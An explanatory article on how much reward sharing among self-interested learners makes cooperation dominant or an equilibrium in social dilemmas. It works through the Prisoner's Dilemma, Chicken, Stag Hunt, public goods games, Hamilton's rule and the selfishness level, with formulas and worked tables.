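# How much reward exchange makes cooperation stable among self-interested learners

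## Social dilemmas and the idea of sharing rewards

In a social dilemma, individuals can make a sacrifice to help their group, but all of them end up worse off if each acts only in its own interest. Farmers gain from routinely giving their animals antibiotics, but the resulting resistance harms everyone. People on a file-sharing network gain from downloading without uploading. In both cases, each person would rather everyone did their part than nobody did, but no one can bring that about alone.

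Software agents face the same problem. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe many AI assistants that work for different users but share an online service with a cap on requests. An assistant that sends requests aggressively serves its own user better, but if too many do, the service slows down for everyone. The researchers simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever set-up earned more. In the larger groups, the population settled on selfish strategies, and total reward was low.

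Repeated dealings, reputations and punishment can all help sustain cooperation. Another remedy is a contract, signed beforehand, under which each party passes on a fixed share of its later earnings. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) calls this reward transfer, or reward exchange when everyone gives up the same share and splits it evenly among the others. A stake in its neighbours' earnings gives a party a reason to care how they do, and the question is how small that stake can be and still sustain cooperation. Parties who know the minimum can avoid sharing more than they need to, which matters if transfers are costly. The minimum also measures how far private interests diverge from common ones in a given situation.

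### Games, equilibria and welfare

In mathematics, a game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a rule that gives every player a reward for each combination of actions. In the simplest kind, all players choose once and simultaneously.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined the notion of stability that most of game theory still starts from. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest testing for one by having all players announce their choices at the same time and seeing whether anybody wants to reconsider.

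Dominance is a stronger property. An action is dominant for a player if it is best whatever the others do, so the player doesn't need to predict their choices. Dominance is strict if the action always does better than the alternatives, and weak if it sometimes only ties with them.

By default, social welfare is the sum of all players' rewards. It does not depend on how the players divide that sum, so a total of 6 counts the same whether two players get 3 each or one gets all 6.

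The standard examples are three two-player games in which each player can cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's reward. The games are symmetric, so swapping the roles gives the other player's reward.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
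| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) sort these games by what motivates a player to defect. Greed is the extra reward for defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating too. Fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses both words strictly for payoff differences, not emotions.

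The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both temptations, since defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore strictly dominant, and two self-interested players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The game goes back to an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the RAND Corporation in January 1950 to show that Nash's equilibrium would not necessarily predict what people do. People in later experiments have often cooperated to some extent, but Holt and Roth point out that cooperation in this game tends to be hard to sustain because it is not an equilibrium.

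In Chicken, players have greed but not fear as a motive to defect. Defecting against a cooperator still earns 4 instead of 3, but defecting against a defector earns 0 instead of 1. If players do not randomise, the equilibria are the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects, and each player would rather be the defector.

Stag Hunt is the reverse, with fear but no greed. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, describe two people who can each hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. If both hunt, they do very well, but a lone hunter gets hurt. It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt, and also for both to forage. With the payoffs in the table, hunting is the better choice only if a player thinks the other is more likely than not to hunt. Neither player wants to exploit the other, so the only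 difficulty is trust.

### What counts as a social dilemma

Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma by three conditions, which must hold for every player:

1. Social welfare is higher when the player cooperates than when it defects, whatever the others do.
2. The player itself earns more by defecting.
3. The player prefers the outcome in which all cooperate to the outcome in which all defect.

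All three games meet the first condition. As players defect one after another, the total reward falls from 6 to 4 to 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 6 to 5 to 0 in Chicken, and from 8 to 3 to 2 in Stag Hunt. The games differ on the second condition. In a strict social dilemma, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by defecting whatever the others do, so universal defection is the only equilibrium and also the worst outcome for the group. Chicken and Stag Hunt are partial social dilemmas, in which a player gains by defecting against at least one combination of the others' choices, but not necessarily all.

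The first condition excludes some games that resemble social dilemmas. Suppose a village needs five people to build a flood wall, and a sixth worker adds nothing. Everyone would like to be among those who stay at home, but more cooperation doesn't raise the total reward once five people have turned up. Other researchers count such games as social dilemmas. Willis and colleagues prefer to see them as a social dilemma mixed with a coordination problem, because the players must also settle who does the work. The difference is partly a matter of labels, but the narrower definition guarantees that enough sharing always makes cooperation worthwhile.

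Whether a game is a social dilemma also depends on how welfare is measured. John Rawls proposed judging a society by its worst-off members. If welfare is the lowest reward instead of the sum of rewards, only Chicken remains a social dilemma. In the other two games, cooperating with a defector lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, so cooperation no longer always raises welfare.

### The villagers' contract

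Willis and colleagues explain reward exchange using the example of a forest that a group of villagers can log without restriction. Each villager profits from every extra tree they fell, so left to themselves, the villagers cut more than the forest can bear and it degrades.

Now the villagers sign a contract under which each gives a fixed proportion of the wood they harvest to the others, split equally. This makes overlogging less attractive for two reasons. A villager who fells an extra tree keeps only part of the wood. Overlogging also reduces the neighbours' later harvests, and because the villager receives a share of those harvests, it lowers the villager's own income too.

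An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose one of seven villagers can gain 10 by overlogging, which reduces the other six villagers' harvests by a total of 30. Without a contract, the villager keeps the full 10 and therefore overlogs. If everyone keeps 40% of their harvest and gives 10% to each of the others, the villager keeps 4 of the gain and loses 3 through the neighbours' smaller harvests, so overlogging still brings a net gain of 1. If everyone keeps 25% and gives 12.5% to each of the others, the villager keeps 2.5 and loses 3.75, so overlogging leaves the villager worse off.

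In general, let n be the number of players and s the retained share, meaning the fraction of its own reward that each player keeps. Willis and colleagues call s the player's self-interest. If rᵢ is what player i earns in the game, its reward after the exchange is

rᵢ′ = s rᵢ + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) × (sum of the others' rewards)

Each player receives a fraction (1 − s)/(n − 1) of every other player's reward. The exchange leaves the total reward unchanged, because the others receive whatever one player gives up. Players share losses in the same way as gains.

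The useful range of s runs from 1/n to 1. At s = 1, the second term vanishes and each player is purely self-interested. At s = 1/n, the fraction (1 − s)/(n − 1) also equals 1/n, so every player receives 1/n of the group's total. Machine learning researchers call this a team reward. A player can then increase what it receives only by increasing the total, which cooperating always does, by the first condition above.

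In the Prisoner's Dilemma, setting s = 1/2 changes the payoffs from 3, 0, 4, 1 to 3, 2, 2, 1. Cooperating now earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 1 against a defector, so it is dominant. Equal division resolves any social dilemma that fits the definition, but players can usually keep more than an equal share of their own rewards. The largest share they can keep while still resolving the dilemma is the symmetrical self-interest level, s*.

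### Transfers, preferences and payments for actions

Reward exchange is different from writing concern for others into an agent's objective, which makes the agent maximise something other than its own reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agent, designed for pairs, maximises (1 − p) times its own reward plus p times its partner's, where p is the level of prosociality. Other designers penalise unequal outcomes, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism with fairness.

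For two players, the prosocial formula is the reward exchange formula with s = 1 − p, but prosocial agents don't transfer any reward to each other. If an agent with p = 0.2 cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and its opponent defects, the agent's internal score is 0.8, but its owner still earns 0 and the defector still earns 4. If both players had signed a contract with s = 0.8, the cooperator would have received 0.8 and the defector would have kept 3.2. Unlike a prosocial preference in the other player's agent, the contract also changes the defector's incentives.

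That matters if the agents belong to different people. Willis and colleagues object that adopting an inner preference may not be rational for a self-interested party. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *CoopEval* that prompting or training language models to be prosocial works only if users or providers choose to do it. The six models they tested always defected in one-shot social dilemmas with no mechanism to support cooperation.

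The objection is weaker for some games than for others. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in Stag Hunt a sufficiently prosocial agent draws even a selfish learning partner towards joint hunting, so an owner who cares only about its own agent's reward may still want to make that agent prosocial. This depends on the partner preferring to hunt once it expects the other agent to hunt too. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner prefers to defect whatever the other agent does, so the prosocial agent loses by cooperating.

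Reward exchange also differs from paying for particular actions. Tewolde and colleagues study contracts in which players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. Such payments can target the exact choice that causes the problem, but in a long game the players may have to specify a payment for every combination of actions in every situation that could arise. Under reward exchange, the players agree on one number before the game begins, and they need to know only what everyone earned.

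### A common currency and binding commitments

All of this rests on two assumptions. The first is that there is a currency all players value equally. Money may come close for firms. The assumption needs more care with artificial agents, because the scale of a reward is often arbitrary. Doubling all of one agent's rewards would not change its best choices when it plays for itself, but it would double what its partners receive under the contract. It would also change the social welfare total, which makes sense only if a unit of reward means the same thing to everybody.

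The second assumption is that commitments are binding. A villager who has promised a share of the harvest would rather keep it once the wood is in the shed. Willis and colleagues don't specify how commitments should be enforced, but they mention courts, smart contracts (programs that execute an agreement automatically when its conditions are met) and agents that submit programs the other side can inspect. Only the transfers need to be enforced, because with a suitable share each villager already prefers to limit their logging.

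### How an independent learner works

The players in much of this research are reinforcement learners, programs that improve by trial and error. They typically play a Markov game, in which the players' joint actions over many steps produce rewards and change a shared state, such as the number of trees left standing. A learner is independent if it improves its policy, its rule for choosing actions, from its own reward while treating the other players as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues used a common version called Q-learning, in which each agent keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a after observing o. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks at random to explore. After each step, it receives a reward r and a new observation o′, and moves the old estimate slightly towards r + γ max Q(o′, a′), where the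 maximum is over the next actions a′ and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, train their agents with another method, proximal policy optimisation, but keep them independent in the same sense. Neither method explicitly represents the other players' learning, so each agent encounters it only as changes in its environment.

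With reward exchange, the agent uses the same learning rule but trains on rᵢ′ instead of rᵢ. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that if all the learners settle on fixed choices without randomising, those choices form a Nash equilibrium of the game the learners were trained on. In a game with several equilibria, such as Stag Hunt, the same learners can end up hunting together or foraging apart, depending on where they started.

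## How much each player can keep when all share equally

The threshold s* depends on what a player gives up by cooperating and on its stake in what the others gain. Hold everyone else's actions fixed, and suppose that cooperating costs the player k of its own reward and gives the others B in total. Under reward exchange, the player bears only a fraction s of its own loss, because the others absorb the rest. It also receives a fraction (1 − s)/(n − 1) of everything the others gain. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

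s × k ≤ ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) × B

Multiplying both sides by n − 1 and collecting the terms that contain s gives s × (B + (n − 1)k) ≤ B. The largest share the player can keep is therefore

s = B/(B + (n − 1)k)

In the villagers' example, a villager who doesn't overlog gives up 10 and saves the other six a total of 30. The formula gives a threshold of 30/(30 + 6 × 10), or one third, which lies between the 40% and 25% tried earlier. At that share, a villager who overlogs keeps 3.33 of the gain and loses 3.33 through the neighbours' smaller harvests.

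The others' choices can change both k and B. A dominant action must be best whatever the others do, so s* is the lowest value the formula gives for any player and any combination of the others' actions. Combinations in which cooperating raises the player's own reward do not limit s*, because the player has no temptation to defect.

### The three example games

The next table applies the formula to the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. A negative k means that the player gains by cooperating.

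| Game | Other player | k | B | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperates | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3/4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | defects | 1 − 0 = 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3/4 |
| Chicken | cooperates | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2/3 |
| Chicken | defects | 0 − 1 = −1 | 4 − 0 = 4 | no limit |
| Stag Hunt | cooperates | 3 − 4 = −1 | 4 − 0 = 4 | no limit |
| Stag Hunt | defects | 1 − 0 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2/3 |

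The value of s* is 3/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 in Chicken and Stag Hunt. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore requires the least sharing, even though it is the only one of the three in which defecting always pays. This is because s* depends only on the worst situation in each game, not on how many situations tempt a player to defect. In that situation, a player who gives up 1 provides the other with 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only 2 in Chicken or Stag Hunt.

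*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* shows how the Prisoner's Dilemma changes at s = 3/4. The row player's reward comes first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each player now receives 3 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, whatever it does itself. Keeping a slightly smaller share makes cooperating the better choice. At s = 0.74, a player facing a cooperator earns 3 by cooperating and 2.96 by defecting. At s = 0.76, defecting is better because it earns 3.04.

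Chicken and Stag Hunt have fewer ties at their thresholds. With s = 2/3, a Chicken player earns 3 from either action against a cooperator, but against a defector it earns 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. In Stag Hunt, a player earns 1 from either action against a defector, but against a cooperator it earns 4 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore weakly dominant in both games.

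Willis and colleagues formally define s* as the largest share each player can keep with cooperating still strictly better. Read literally, no largest share exists, because players are indifferent at the threshold. It is easier to treat s* as a limit and have players keep slightly less when ties would be a problem.

### Why equal division is always enough

The first condition for a social dilemma, that cooperating always raises welfare, means that B > k. The formula gives s* > 1/n when nB > B + (n − 1)k, which simplifies to the same condition. Players can therefore keep more than an equal share in any game that fits the definition, though only slightly more if the benefit to the others barely exceeds the cooperator's sacrifice.

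The sixth worker at the flood wall shows what goes wrong without the condition. The work costs that villager something and benefits nobody, so B = 0 and the formula gives zero. Even with equal division, the villager would rather stay at home, and the group is better off if they do.

### Changes to the payoffs that leave the threshold alone

Both k and B are differences between rewards, so adding 100 to all of a player's rewards doesn't change s*. Multiplying everyone's rewards by the same positive number multiplies k and B by that number, so their ratio stays the same.

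In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) prove the same property for a related measure and contrast it with the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the price of anarchy is 6/2 = 3. Giving each player an additional fixed 100 lowers it to 206/202, or about 1.02, but leaves the incentive to defect unchanged. The price of anarchy measures how much the group loses by failing to cooperate, relative to what it has, while the threshold s* measures how much sharing is needed to remove the temptation to defect.

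Rescaling only one player's rewards changes s*, which is why the players' rewards must be in a common currency. Suppose one player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma double. Cooperating now lowers that player's reward by 2 and still raises the other's by 3, so that player can keep at most 3/5 of its rewards. The other player could keep 6/7, but both must keep the same share, so s* falls from 3/4 to 3/5.

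A fixed payment to one player does not change s*, but it can make the contract unattractive to that player. If one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives an extra 100 whatever happens, then under a contract with s = 3/4 that player gives 25 of it to the other and can gain at most 2 from cooperation. The threshold therefore indicates whether players would cooperate once the contract is in force, but not whether they would sign it.

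Playing the same game a known number of times does not change s* either, as Willis and colleagues argue by backward induction. In the last round, players have no future to consider, so they act as they would in a single game. Nothing they do in the round before can influence that outcome, so they act the same way there too, and so on back to the first round. But in a forest, each round changes the next, so k and B have to include the effect of today's logging on later harvests.

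### What happens as the group grows

Because n is in the denominator, larger groups need to share more if a cooperator's cost and the total benefit to the others both stay fixed. Often at least one of them changes with group size, so larger groups don't always need to share more.

Willis and colleagues extend the Prisoner's Dilemma to many players by keeping the total benefit fixed. A cooperator gives the others 3 between them, and a defector gains 1. In their notation, the total benefit is c and the gain from defecting is d, so that

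s* = c/(c + d(n − 1))

With c = 3 and d = 1, the threshold is 3/4 for two players, 3/7 for five and 3/22 for twenty, and it approaches zero as the group grows. At every group size, each player earns 3 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects, so the possible gain per player stays the same. But in a group of twenty, each of the nineteen co-players receives only about 0.16 from any one cooperator. They have little extra reward to pass back, so the cooperator needs a large stake in all of them.

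In the corresponding versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt, a player in the critical situation gives up d and provides the others with a total of c − d. The threshold becomes (c − d)/(c + d(n − 2)), which is 2/3 for two players, 1/3 for five and about 0.095 for twenty.

The value of s* does not depend on whether a cooperator's benefit reaches everybody or only one neighbour. Under reward exchange, a player holds the same stake in each of the others, so only the total benefit to them matters. Willis and colleagues obtain the same s* for four different patterns of who affects whom, although in some of them players can keep more if transfers can be unequal.

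Benefits don't always have to be divided, though. Once someone uploads a file to a network, another user can download it without leaving less for the rest. The many-player Prisoner's Dilemma that Apt and Schäfer analyse works like this. A cooperator pays a cost, and every other player receives the full benefit b. If the cost is k, the total benefit is B = b(n − 1), and the factor n − 1 cancels:

s* = b/(b + k)

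With b = 3 and k = 1, players can keep 3/4 of their rewards whether there are two of them or twenty.

### Public goods

In a public goods game, each of n players decides how much of a private budget to pay into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by m, a number between 1 and n, and divides it equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. Each dollar contributed returns m dollars to the group but only m/n dollars to the contributor.

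Contributing a dollar therefore costs the contributor k = 1 − m/n and gives the others B = m(n − 1)/n. Putting these into the general formula gives

s* = m/n

A quicker argument gives the same result. Everybody receives the same amount from the pot, so exchanging those payments changes nothing, and the contract affects only the money players hold back. After the exchange, a dollar held back is worth s to its owner and a dollar contributed is worth m/n, so contributing is better when s is below m/n.

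The following table compares the three kinds of game, with numbers chosen so that all of them start from the same threshold.

| What cooperation does | s* for n = 2 | s* for n = 5 | s* for n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 and gives the others 3 in total | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Costs 1 and gives each other player 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Contributes to a public good with m = 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.075 |

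The last row assumes that m stays at 1.5 as the group grows. If m instead rises in proportion to the number of players, m/n stays constant and so does s*. How a larger group fares therefore depends on how much an additional member benefits from what the others do, and whether that leaves less for everyone else.

### Partial sharing can produce partial cooperation

In the examples so far, players defect entirely if they share even slightly too little. In their later work on Markov games, Willis and colleagues give an example in which cooperation increases in stages as players share more. Each player has one dollar and may contribute any part of it. The organiser multiplies contributions by a high rate up to a threshold and by a lower rate above it. Both rates lie between 1 and n, so without a contract each player does best by contributing nothing.

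The rule for ordinary public goods now applies separately to each part of the dollar. Take five players, and suppose the first 50 cents from each earns a multiplier of 3 and the rest earns 1.5. The thresholds are 3/5 and 1.5/5:

| Retained share | Best contribution | Each player's final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | nothing | $1.00 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.6 | 50 cents | $2.00 |
| Below 0.3 | the whole dollar | $2.25 |

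Here s* is 0.3, because the dilemma counts as resolved only when welfare is as high as possible. But players who keep just under 60% already obtain four fifths of the possible gain. To get the last 25 cents each, they would have to halve the share they keep. If transfers are costly, it could be sensible to stop at just under 60%, and s* alone would not show this. The same is likely true of many situations in which people can cooperate to varying degrees, such as deciding how many trees to leave standing.

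### A small retained share can be a mild demand

When each player in a group of twenty keeps 3/22 of its own reward, or about 14%, it still values a unit of that reward three times as highly as a unit of any other player's. This is because each player gives 1/22 of its reward to each of the nineteen others and receives 1/22 of what each of them earns. Two players who each keep 3/4 value their rewards in the same ratio.

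The relative weight w captures this comparison. It is the stake in one other player's reward divided by the stake in one's own:

w = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s)

Purely self-interested players have w = 0, and players who share everything equally have w = 1. Dividing the first inequality in this section by s turns it into

k ≤ w × B

The smallest weight that sustains cooperation is therefore k/B, again taken at the least favourable combination of actions. The number of players has dropped out, except where it affects k or B. For the same three games as before, the required weights are:

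| What cooperation does | w for n = 2 | w for n = 5 | w for n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 and gives the others 3 in total | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Costs 1 and gives each other player 3 | 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.018 |
| Contributes to a public good with m = 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

By this measure, the first game is equally demanding at every size, although s* falls towards zero. In the second game, s* stays the same, but cooperation gets easier as the group grows because a cooperator helps more people while giving up the same reward. Only the public goods game gets harder by both measures, and its required weight never exceeds 1/m, or about 0.67.

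Apt and Schäfer's measure also tracks concern for others rather than the share retained, and they too find that group size has opposite effects in their Prisoner's Dilemma and in public goods games. They add that experimental economists have observed that the temptation to free ride grows with group size and shrinks as the multiplier rises. These observations support using such measures to describe temptation, but they do not test whether sharing contracts would remove it.

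Willis and colleagues choose the shares for their experiments by a similar ratio. They start with agents that value their own reward twenty times as highly as any one co-player's and lower the ratio until the weights are equal, because an agent typically has to choose between taking a benefit and leaving it to another agent. With seven agents, each keeps about 77% of its own reward at a ratio of 20 to 1 and about 14% at equal weights.

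The retained share s is still a better measure than w of how much reward players must transfer. In the first game, two players pass on 25% of their rewards and twenty players pass on 86%. If every transfer carried a fee, the larger group would pay more than three times as much per unit earned, even though its members valued one another no more than the two players did. w is the better measure of how much the contract requires players to value one another.

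### The same inequality in biology

The condition k ≤ wB has a counterpart in evolutionary theory. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, considers how natural selection can favour a gene that makes an animal help others at its own expense. Relatives tend to carry copies of the same gene, so the gene can spread if the help goes to them. The coefficient of relationship, r, is approximately the chance that a relative carries a copy. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. The gene spreads only if the relative gains more than 1/r units of reproductive success for each unit the altruist loses.

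Biologists usually write this as rb > c and call it Hamilton's rule, where relatedness r takes the place of the relative weight w, b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is the cost to the actor. Two players who each keep 2/3 of their rewards, the threshold in Chicken and Stag Hunt, have w = 1/2, so each values the other's reward half as much as their own. Hamilton's rule gives full siblings the same weight on each other's reproductive success. The rule also covers selfishness. Hamilton notes that a gene for taking from a relative can spread only if the taker gains at least r times what the relative loses. Similarly, under a sharing contract, defecting is worthwhile only if the player gains more than w times what the others lose.

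Players can negotiate their shares, but an animal cannot choose how closely it is related to its neighbours. A designer can give learning agents any degree of relatedness. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each of 64 agents a different sequence of six artificial genes, covering every possible combination of two variants per gene. The agents learned to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with one another by Q-learning. Each agent's reward was its own payoff plus h times its opponent's, where h was the fraction of genes they had in common. An agent could recognise its opponent but could not see the opponent's genes.

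The agents learned to cooperate with opponents for whom h exceeded c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the added term, they all defected. Both results held whether the population began with cooperators, defectors or a mixture. The agents did not exchange rewards, but the experiment is relevant to reward exchange because a player's reward under exchange is s × (its own reward + w × the others' rewards), and multiplying by s doesn't change which action is best. The test was easy because each agent considered only its immediate reward, and the cost and benefit of cooperating did not depend on what the opponent did.

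That last simplification also makes Hamilton's rule hard for biologists to apply. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, explains that a single cost and a single benefit may not describe real cooperation, because the contributions of several individuals can combine in complicated ways. Biologists often respond by estimating b and c as slopes in a linear regression of offspring number on the tendency to cooperate. This always gives the correct direction of change for the generation studied, but only because the researcher already knows that change. van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, allows additional terms, including one for effects that arise only when both parties cooperate.

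In both Chicken and Stag Hunt, cooperating lowers a player's reward by 1 against one kind of opponent and raises it by 1 against another. Evolution depends on how often each kind of encounter occurs. The threshold s* does not depend on those frequencies, because cooperation is dominant only if it is the better choice even in the least favourable case. Two Stag Hunt players who are almost certain to hunt must therefore still share a third of their rewards in case one of them forages.

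## How the meaning of stable changes the amount

The Stag Hunt players have to share that much only because s* requires cooperation to be dominant. Apt and Schäfer require only that some outcome with the highest possible welfare be a Nash equilibrium. Players then have no reason to stop cooperating if they expect each other to cooperate, but they may not expect that.

### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer add a multiple α of social welfare to what each player earns. If pᵢ is player i's payoff in the game, the player now tries to maximise

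pᵢ + α × (social welfare)

The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some welfare-maximising outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. That outcome remains an equilibrium at any larger α.

The level is calculated from what happens when one player deviates from a best outcome. The deviation's appeal factor is the player's gain divided by the welfare lost. The player has no reason to deviate if α times the lost welfare is at least as large as the gain, so α must be at least the appeal factor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects from joint cooperation raises its own reward from 3 to 4 and lowers welfare from 6 to 4, so the appeal factor is 1/2. With α = 1/2, the player's own reward plus α times welfare is 3 + 3 = 6 if it cooperates and 4 + 2 = 6 if it defects.

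Some games have several best outcomes, all with the same welfare. If a player can gain by moving from one of them to another, no multiple of welfare can offset the gain. Apt and Schäfer call a best outcome stable if no player can gain in this way. They prove that a finite game has a finite selfishness level exactly when it has a stable best outcome. Each stable best outcome has a largest appeal factor, and the selfishness level is the smallest of these numbers.

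In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a coin from the other if the sides match and loses a coin if they differ. The total is always zero, so all four outcomes tie as best for the group, but none is stable because the loser would always gain by switching. The selfishness level is therefore infinite.

Willis and colleagues object that this method does not explain where the additional reward comes from. Rescaling answers the objection. The altered payoffs add up to 1 + nα times the original total, so Apt and Schäfer divide them all by 1 + nα, which changes nobody's best choice. Each player then has a fraction α/(1 + nα) of every other player's reward and keeps the following share of its own:

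s = (1 + α)/(1 + nα)

This is equivalent to reward exchange. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, α = 1/2 gives s = 1.5/2 = 3/4, which equals s*, and a relative weight of w = α/(1 + α) = 1/3. Purely self-interested players have α = 0, and s falls towards equal division as α grows without limit.

### Equilibrium is easier to reach than dominance

The two measures agree whenever a cooperator's cost and the benefit to the others do not depend on what the others do, as in the many-player Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games of the previous section. They disagree in Stag Hunt. Hunting together is already an equilibrium, so α = 0 and the players can keep all their rewards, whereas s* is 2/3. The selfishness level depends only on deviations from joint cooperation, but the temptation to defect in Stag Hunt arises when the other player defects.

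*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) shows what game remains when the players in a two-player dilemma share just enough reward to reach the selfishness level. Chicken is always resolved, because greed is the only motive to defect and this amount of sharing exactly cancels it. The Prisoner's Dilemma adds a second motive, fear, which is the loss from cooperating with a defector. It is resolved if fear is no larger than greed, and otherwise becomes a Stag Hunt.

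In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, greed and fear both equal 1, which is just inside the limit. Now suppose that two defectors earn 1.5 each instead of 1, so that fear rises to 1.5. The selfishness level stays at 1/2, since the reward for joint defection does not enter into it, but s* falls from 3/4 to 5/8. If the players keep 70% of their rewards, which lies between the two thresholds, one player's payoffs are:

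| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 1.2 |
| **Defect** | 2.8 | 1.5 |

Each player now prefers to do whatever the other does. The contract removes the gain from exploiting a cooperator, but a player will still cooperate only if they think the other is at least 60% likely to do so. The next table compares the thresholds for all four games.

| Game | α | Share at which joint cooperation is an equilibrium | s* |
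|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with more fear | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for requiring dominance. A player who suspects that others will deviate from a good equilibrium may deviate too, even if the game has no other equilibrium. And if several best outcomes are equilibria, the players may not know which one to aim for.

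They illustrate the second problem with a three-player game about paying taxes. Public projects are worth more than private spending, but the government wastes the money if everyone pays. The total reward is 6 if all three pay, 7 if two pay, 5 if one pays and 0 if nobody does. With s = 3/5, each outcome with exactly one evader becomes an equilibrium, so the game counts as resolved under Apt and Schäfer's standard. But the evader gets 3 and the others get 2 each, so every player would rather be the evader. The contract does not determine who that will be, and if all three evade, they get nothing.

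Willis and colleagues accept the weaker standard if the players have a way to assign each of them an action, such as a public draw. The right threshold depends partly on how well the players can coordinate. A group that can agree on a plan, and whose members expect each other to follow it, can use the selfishness level and keep more of its rewards, while strangers who cannot communicate have reason to use s*.

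### Why some games have an infinite threshold

So far the players have had a few distinct actions. When they can choose any amount, the selfishness level can be infinite even though the game has a stable best outcome. Apt and Schäfer show this for a simple commons. Each player i harvests an amount xᵢ between 0 and 1 and earns

pᵢ = xᵢ × (1 − total harvest)

or nothing if the total exceeds 1. Welfare is highest when the total harvest is 1/2.

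Suppose that two players harvest 1/4 each and one of them takes slightly more. Its gain is roughly proportional to the increase, while the welfare loss is proportional to the square of the increase:

| Extra harvest | Player's gain | Welfare lost | Appeal factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.0001 | 24 |
| 0.001 | 0.000249 | 0.000001 | 249 |

The welfare curve is flat at the best outcome, so a small step away from that outcome barely reduces the group's welfare. The player's own reward is still rising there, so the appeal factor grows without limit as the step shrinks, and no finite α is large enough to make the outcome stable. The same happens in Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

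When a game's selfishness level is infinite, nothing short of equal division makes a best outcome an equilibrium. If each player receives exactly 1/n of the total, nobody can gain by moving away from a best outcome. In Matching Pennies, for example, equal division leaves both players indifferent between all outcomes. Apt and Schäfer conclude that no amount of involving the players in social welfare will make them choose a best outcome. This is true for every finite α, but it leaves out equal division, which is the limit as α goes to infinity.

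It does not mean that lesser sharing is useless. With relative weight w, player 1 in the two-player commons maximises

(x₁ + w x₂)(1 − x₁ − x₂)

Setting the derivative with respect to x₁ to zero gives 1 − 2x₁ − (1 + w)x₂ = 0. Both players face the same condition, so each harvests 1/(3 + w) and the total is 2/(3 + w). The results are:

| Retained share | Relative weight | Total harvest | Welfare, relative to the best |
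|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 89% |
| 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.600 | 96% |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.571 | 98% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.500 | 100% |

The players recover almost two thirds of the lost welfare by passing on a quarter of their rewards. Passing on the last quarter recovers the rest, which is only 4% of the best total. If transfers have a cost, stopping short of the optimum may well be better.

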